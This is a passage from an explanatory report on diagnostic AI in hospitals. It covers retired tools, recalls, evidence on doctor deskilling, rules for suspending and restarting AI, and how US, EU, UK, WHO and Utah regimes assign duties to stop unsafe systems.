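Between 2024 and 2026, American hospitals publicly described dropping several AI tools, but for reasons other than missed disease. *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that Baptist Health South Florida dropped a program that advised patients where to seek care. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and in 90% of cases it recommended urgent or emergency care when something more suitable was available. Other hospitals dropped tools because of privacy concerns or difficult installation. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) gives another example, cameras meant to prevent falls at Renown, a health system in Nevada. *The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nebraska Medicine ended a trial of AI for its cancer registry when accuracy levelled off near 80%.

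Some clinics have rejected diagnostic AI after testing it on their own patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes a three-month trial at Stanford of software that points out polyps, bowel growths that can become cancer. Doctors found adenomas, the main precancerous kind, in 40.1% of examinations with the software and 41.8% without it, and the unit did not keep the software. AuntMinnieEurope reports that in tests at a UK breast unit in Derby and Burton, AI recalled more women and missed significantly more cancers than the unit's human readers did.

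Recalls of AI devices are better documented than hospitals' decisions to suspend them. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. MedTech Dive reports that 60 of them accounted for 182 recall events, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors, and that 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A recall can mean a software correction rather than withdrawal, so these figures don't show how many hospitals switched a device off.

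The shortage of known cases may be partly because few are reported. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors only in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Most hospitals would also struggle to detect a rise in misses, as the previous section explained.

### Can readers take the work back?

The more work an AI has taken over, the harder it is to switch off. In the Córdoba trial, the AI strategy cut reading by 63.6%, so a programme that had reduced its staff to match would have about 2.7 times as much reading to do after a suspension. If one radiologist read each examination instead of two, this would fall to about 1.4 times, but the programme would probably miss more cancers.

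The breast-screening programme in Denmark's Capital Region is less exposed to a shutdown of its AI. Vejborg (2026), in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*, reports that the AI replaces one of two readers for low-risk women, and a radiologist still reads every examination. The reading workload fell by about a third, so withdrawing the AI would raise it by about half from its current level.

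Extra readers are hard to find at short notice. Healthcare in Europe cites a UK census that found a 29% shortfall in consultant radiologists while demand for imaging grew by 8%. Hospitals that share an AI supplier can't rely on each other for cover either, because a software fault would leave them all short of readers at once. A programme should therefore decide before it starts how many days it could work without the AI.

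Readers may also be worse at the work than before. The main evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced polyp-detecting software in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

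| Examinations without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| With at least one adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Examinations that found cancer | 6 | 8 |

The six-point fall in the detection rate (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Romańczyk told Fortune (Rogelberg, 2025) that over-reliance on the AI may be part of the reason. Detection of the most dangerous growths showed no decline, but there were too few of these growths to rule one out.

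Zhou doubts that the AI caused the whole drop. Patients in the second period were younger and more often male, and the adjustment may have missed other differences. The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. It is also unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the season or a longer trend could explain some of the change. The Hospitalist reports that the drop was larger in clinics that started with higher detection rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even skilled doctors are affected, but clinics with an unusually good first three months would tend to fall back anyway.

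A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
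|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. For the experienced doctors, though, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year Japanese study in which detection without AI did not decline. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this result reassuring.

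The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish result may apply to the first weeks of a suspension, when readers also have the most extra work, and the Norwegian result to the following months. If sensitivity in the invented programme fell from 85% to 67%, the same proportional drop as detection in Poland, readers alone would miss between six and seven of the 20 people each quarter. In that case, even with enough readers, suspension would reduce harm only if the programme was missing more than eight people a quarter with the AI.

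Neither study tested reading from images, where the effect could be larger or smaller. A programme can measure it by having readers regularly assess some cases without the AI, including past cases with confirmed disease. The random audit in the previous section already does this and also keeps readers in practice.

### Why restarting needs stronger evidence

If the same limit applied to stopping and restarting, software with an error rate close to it would keep switching on and off by chance, and each change would disrupt the readers' work. Software that has already failed also warrants more doubt. Suppose the invented programme suspended its AI after three misses in a quarter and restarted it after any quarter in shadow mode with fewer than three. Software that misses 10% of people with the disease, twice the limit, would pass that restart test 68% of the time.

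The restart test should instead require proof that the software meets the original target. By the earlier calculation, finding all of 59 people with the disease shows a sensitivity above 95%. Software that misses 10% would pass this test once in 500 attempts. Good software can also fail, so a programme should use more than 59 past cases if it has them and decide in advance how many misses to allow.

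### From repair to normal use

The first step is to find the cause. Finlayson and colleagues sort possible causes into changes in technology, in patients or settings, and in behaviour. For example, an update to the hospital's records system may change the definition of a variable that the model uses, and correcting the link between the two may be enough. A new kind of patient may require retraining the model. If nobody finds the cause, a return to normal figures is weak evidence that the problem is fixed, because the same fault could come back.

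Meanwhile, the hospital has to trace the patients whom the fault may have harmed. A fault in mammography software that involved no AI shows how this can be done. Sectra's *Q&A* (2025) explains that a doctor who accidentally pressed "Normal" twice could also mark the next woman's examination as normal, although no radiologist had looked at it at that stage. The company sent each affected screening programme in Denmark, Norway and Sweden a list of possible cases. The programmes reviewed them and contacted women with a wrong result, including those already in treatment whose diagnosis might have been late. Every customer then installed a corrected version or changed its settings.

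Such a list depends on good records. The Royal College of Radiologists says in draft guidance that UK providers must keep a register of imaging software that records the current version and the year it was installed. The year alone is too imprecise to identify patients, so hospitals should log the exact date of every change and store the software version with each result.

The list can also be long. In one quarter, the AI in the invented programme clears about 2,000 people, and readers with time for two extra cases a day would need four years to reread all their images. The programme could run the repaired software on the stored images and have readers start with the people whose results change. They should also check a random sample of the rest, because the repaired software may repeat some of the old mistakes.

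The repaired and locked software is then tested on cases not used in the repair, and after that it runs in shadow mode. Shadow mode can begin with the examinations that readers handled during the suspension, which saves time. A month of live cases would show whether the AI flags and refers the expected share of people, but would include only six or seven people with the disease, too few to measure sensitivity.

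The AI can then return in stages. For the invented programme, the plan might look like this:

| Stage | Who decides | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Readers decide every case and don't see the AI's output | The shares flagged and referred are normal on every machine |
| Support at one site | Readers decide every case, but see the AI's answer after recording their own | Disagreements are no more common than before the fault |
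| Partial coverage | The AI clears only the lowest-scoring half of the people it used to clear | Rereading finds no excess of misses |
| Normal coverage, one site at a time | The AI decides its usual share | Extra rereading continues for a year |

Readers still have to read every case in the first two stages, so extra staff are needed until the third. A hospital that budgets only for the repair will be tempted to skip the stages that protect patients most.

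The Danish programme also introduced its AI in stages, though not after a fault. From November 2021, the AI replaced one reader only for women who scored below 36 on a scale of 1 to 100. In May 2022, the programme raised the limit to cover its whole low-risk group. Recalls fell from 2.72% before the change to 2.29% after it. Vejborg lists interval cancers as the next thing to study, so the programme moved to the second stage before it knew how many cancers it had missed in the first. Most programmes would face the same problem, because waiting two years at each stage is rarely practical. They can manage the risk by rereading more of the cleared cases whenever they expand the AI's coverage.

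## What do regulators require?

No general law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom sets a minimum sensitivity for diagnostic AI or requires a doctor to read cases where the AI's confidence is low. Manufacturers propose the figures, and regulators or certifiers accept or reject them for each product. The duty to stop an unsafe system also falls mainly on manufacturers. The EU's AI Act will extend that duty to hospitals, but not before August 2028 for medical devices.

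### The American rule for retinal software

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018, it also created a legal category for this kind of software. IDx-DR and later products in the category must meet conditions called special controls, which are listed in *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* of the US federal regulations (eCFR). Manufacturers must measure sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, give a confidence interval for each, and test how the results vary with the operator and the camera. The rule sets no minimum value for any of these measures.

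Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces the FDA's decision summary, gives the thresholds set for the software as 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, based partly on "prespecified regulatory requirements". The FDA authorised the software although the confidence interval for its sensitivity extended below 85%. Later products usually have to show that they are as safe and effective as one already on the market, a route called 510(k) clearance. IDx-DR's results therefore serve as an informal benchmark, although the regulations set no pass mark.

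The special controls require a warning that the software gives only a screening diagnosis and that patients need follow-up care, but they don't require a clinician to read the photographs. IDx-DR's own warnings also cover patients whose photographs are too poor for the software to use. If the software gives no result, the clinic should immediately retest the patient or refer them to an eye specialist. If staff have already widened the patient's pupils, the patient should see a specialist. The warnings contain no similar rule for sharp photographs that are hard for the software to classify.

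The authorisation also limits IDx-DR to one camera model, the Topcon NW400. In a small test with 24 people and 240 sets of images, results agreed 99.6% of the time across operators and cameras. Restricting the camera is a simple way to avoid the shifts between machines that affected the mammography and tuberculosis software described earlier.

### Can a manufacturer move the cut-off?

An American manufacturer can change a cut-off without new clearance if the FDA has authorised the change in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which the agency reviews together with the product. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects.

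The 2024 edition of the same guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, explains that a law passed in December 2022 exempts a change from a new submission if it is consistent with an authorised plan. The exemption covers changes in general, so it can include a change to a cut-off.

| Change | New submission to the FDA? |
|---|---|
| A hospital picks another setting that the authorised instructions allow | No, because the product is the same |
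| The manufacturer moves the cut-off as its plan describes, and the new cut-off passes the plan's tests | No |
| The manufacturer has no plan, and the move could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Yes |
| The new cut-off fails the plan's tests | The plan doesn't cover its release |
| The manufacturer wants to use the software for another disease | Generally yes |

The last row follows from a limit on planned changes, which must generally stay within the product's intended use (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*). The current guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

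Healthcare Dive describes one of the FDA's examples, software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to raise fewer false alarms without losing sensitivity. Under that plan, the manufacturer couldn't reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold if the model then missed more unstable patients.

Regulators also guard against gradual decline. A competitor that seeks clearance by comparison with a product that has a plan must compare its own product with the version from before any changes under the plan. Hospitals have less protection. The label should tell them that the product has a plan and that its performance may change, but they still need to run each update on their own past cases, as described earlier.

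### After the sale

The FDA has so far set no error rate at which a hospital or manufacturer must suspend diagnostic AI. In its January 2025 draft guidance on the life cycle of AI devices, the agency recommends that manufacturers plan how to detect and respond to a fall in performance. In September 2025, the agency requested public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including what should trigger a closer assessment. Neither document is binding. A revised quality-system rule took effect on 2 February 2026, but it covers device manufacturers in general and sets no specific limit on AI errors.

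If a device is unsafe, the manufacturer normally starts the recall itself. It must tell the FDA within ten working days if it corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health. The FDA can order a recall when there is a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, but the federal reporting rules don't require them to stop using the device. The reports will include few of an AI's misses, since hospitals seldom learn of them.

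### The European Union now

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation, is the main European law in force for diagnostic AI. It sets no minimum sensitivity and no rule for referring uncertain cases. A manufacturer that has reason to believe its device breaks the regulation must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, and national authorities can order the manufacturer to act. The manufacturer must also report serious incidents within 15 days, and sooner after a death. An incident can count even if the harm was indirect, such as when a patient goes untreated after a false negative.

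The regulation also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in certain less serious incidents above the rate they expected. This is the closest it comes to a safety limit. But the manufacturer supplies both the expected rate and the statistical method, and a method that needs many cases will be slow to detect a rise when the disease is rare.

### What the AI Act will add

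The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in medical devices that need certification by an outside body, as most diagnostic software does. Four of the Act's articles deal directly with thresholds, referral and suspension.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the manufacturer must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions. Buyers can therefore see the figure, but the Act doesn't specify what it should be.

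*Article 14* requires manufacturers to design the system so that people can oversee it. The people in charge must be able to override any output, halt the system with a stop button or something similar, and stay aware of automation bias. The article does not require a person to read each case, so a system that clears mammograms without human review could comply. It does require two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on certain biometric identifications, but it has no similar requirement for medical AI.

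Under *Article 20*, a manufacturer that has reason to think its system does not comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system presents a risk, the manufacturer must also inform the authorities and investigate the cause with the hospital that reported the risk.

*Article 26* requires the hospital itself to monitor the system and, if it has reason to consider that normal use may present a risk, to inform the manufacturer and the authorities and suspend use. European product law defines risk here as potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose, so the mere possibility of an error is not enough.

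Article 26 has no exception for a shortage of readers, even though, as calculated earlier, a hospital with too few readers can do less harm by continuing to use a faulty AI than by suspending it. A hospital could argue that the harm from a shutdown affects what is "acceptable" under that wording, but it would be safer to have enough readers available.

Hospitals must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months is too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer may take two years to appear.

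### Which systems, and from when?

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and from 2 December 2027 for the other main group of high-risk systems, which the Act lists by use.

Software already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole model, so a manufacturer can keep selling new copies of an unchanged product. Vara's autonomous mode, certified in September 2026, could stay outside the new duties for years if Vara starts selling it before August 2028 and does not significantly change its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, which may affect some public hospitals. It is unclear whether a new cut-off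 alone would count as a significant design change.

The Commission might also narrow some of these duties before they take effect. By August 2027, it must specify where medical-device law already gives equal protection, so that manufacturers don't have to meet the same requirement twice. It can limit Articles 14, 15 and 20 in this way, but not Article 26, so the hospital's duty to suspend use would remain.

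The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise the device rules and move medical devices to the part of the AI Act's list of product laws where most of the Act doesn't apply directly. If legislators adopted that change as proposed, hospitals would lose the explicit duty to suspend use of an AI system unless the device rules added one.

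### Britain, WHO and hospital accreditation

Great Britain's post-market surveillance rules, in force since June 2025, also require manufacturers to collect data on their devices in use, report serious incidents within 15 days at most, look for trends and take corrective action. The rules apply to medical devices generally and set no error rate for AI. The Royal College of Radiologists gives hospitals more specific advice, but this is professional guidance, not regulation.

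WHO comes closer to a fixed standard in its prequalification scheme, which lists products that have passed its assessment. WHO's draft specification, *Screening and Triage of TB Using Computer Aided Detection Software* (2024), says that products must meet minimum performance requirements. WHO checks compliance in later audits and delists products that fail, but delisting doesn't switch off software that a clinic already uses. The scheme covers software that replaces a human reader and is used for people aged 15 and over. Manufacturers must state the software's version and release date. WHO leaves it to health ministries and programme managers to show that the software benefits their own population.

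In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI use with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance recommends that hospitals set up governance, monitor the quality of their tools and report safety events confidentially. Of the American documents here, it applies most directly to hospitals, but it is voluntary and sets no numerical limit for misses or suspension.

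### Utah's prescription pilot

In a Utah pilot, an AI made by the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions but doesn't diagnose disease. The AI gains independence after doctors have reviewed an initial batch of its decisions, and the pilot also has a referral rule. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes.

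According to Healthesystems, a doctor reviews prescription renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision after it is made, and a third phase follows. Fortune (2026) instead reports that doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, which could mean many more reviews.

Utah's pilot of Doctronic's AI for prescription refills still had its initial review by doctors in place at the last report. About three months after the pilot launched in January 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that a licensed practitioner had to authorise every request. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, which covers results published in May, also describes the pilot as being in its first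 phase, with doctors reviewing the AI's work.

According to TechTarget, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations. At those rates, 250 requests would produce 180 recommendations, and doctors would disagree with about 16 of them. The state office reports no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic rated the disagreements it had analysed by then as minor-to-moderate risk at most. But the reviewing doctors work for Doctronic, so the state's planned independent review matters. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that clinicians who oversee medical licensing in Utah felt blindsided by the pilot.

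A batch of 250 can reveal common errors but not rare ones. Even if doctors found no dangerous renewal among 250, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. After 1,000 reviews without one, the upper limit would be 0.3%. A programme that copies this approach for diagnosis should base the batch size on the number of people with the disease, because 250 ordinary cases in the invented screening programme would include only about two people with it.

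### Who has to act?

| Regime | Minimum sensitivity | Human review | Who must stop an unsafe system |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule for retinal software | None, though IDx-DR had a threshold of 85% | None required in the rule; IDx-DR's warnings call for a retest or referral if there is no result | Manufacturer; the FDA can order a recall |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | None | No general requirement | Manufacturer; national authorities can order action |
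| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | "Appropriate" accuracy | People must be able to override and stop the system | Manufacturer and hospital |
| Great Britain's surveillance rules | None | No general requirement | Manufacturer |
| WHO prequalification | Minimum performance for listing | Covers software that replaces a reader | WHO removes the product from its list |
| Joint Commission guidance | None | Left to the hospital | Hospital, under voluntary guidance |
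| Utah pilot | Not applicable | A doctor authorises every renewal in the first phase | The state can require changes |

Most of these regimes work better when a fault affects the product everywhere than when it affects one hospital. The manufacturer of the AI that failed on Philips mammography machines, for example, might see acceptable figures overall. Only the hospital would be able to notice the fault, and until 2028 neither the American nor the EU-wide device rules clearly oblige it to suspend the AI. Negligence law and national rules may still require this, but they give a hospital little help in choosing a limit beforehand.

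### Should the law fix a number?

A legal minimum would be easy to enforce. Manufacturers could no longer decide what "appropriate" means, and a hospital couldn't explain away a bad result after buying the product. A minimum would also open the choice between misses and false alarms to public debate. That choice is now often built into a cut-off that few patients know about.

However, the same percentage can mean different things in different studies. IDx-DR would have failed a legal minimum sensitivity of 90% that its close predecessor would have met, partly because their studies used different reference standards. The law would also need a minimum specificity, or software could pass by flagging nearly everybody. Strict minimums for both could then keep software such as CAD4TB, which missed WHO's 2014 target, out of clinics that have no other X-ray reader.

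A fixed limit for suspension would be even harder to justify. Suppose the law required suspension after three misses in a quarter, and 100 hospitals the size of the invented programme used software that missed exactly 5% of cases. Seven or eight hospitals would have to switch it off each quarter by chance alone. Numbers in legislation are also slow to change, and even WHO took 11 years to replace its tuberculosis target.

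It makes more sense for the law to require manufacturers and hospitals to state their own numbers than to choose one for every disease. Each manufacturer would declare a minimum sensitivity and specificity for each use, along with the reference standard. Each hospital would record its safety limit and name the person who can suspend the system. For software that closes cases without a human reader, regulators could go further and set the minimum for one disease and one reference standard. They would also have to decide whether the measured value or the lower bound of its confidence interval must reach that minimum. In IDx-DR's trial, the measured sensitivity reached 85%, but the lower bound did not.
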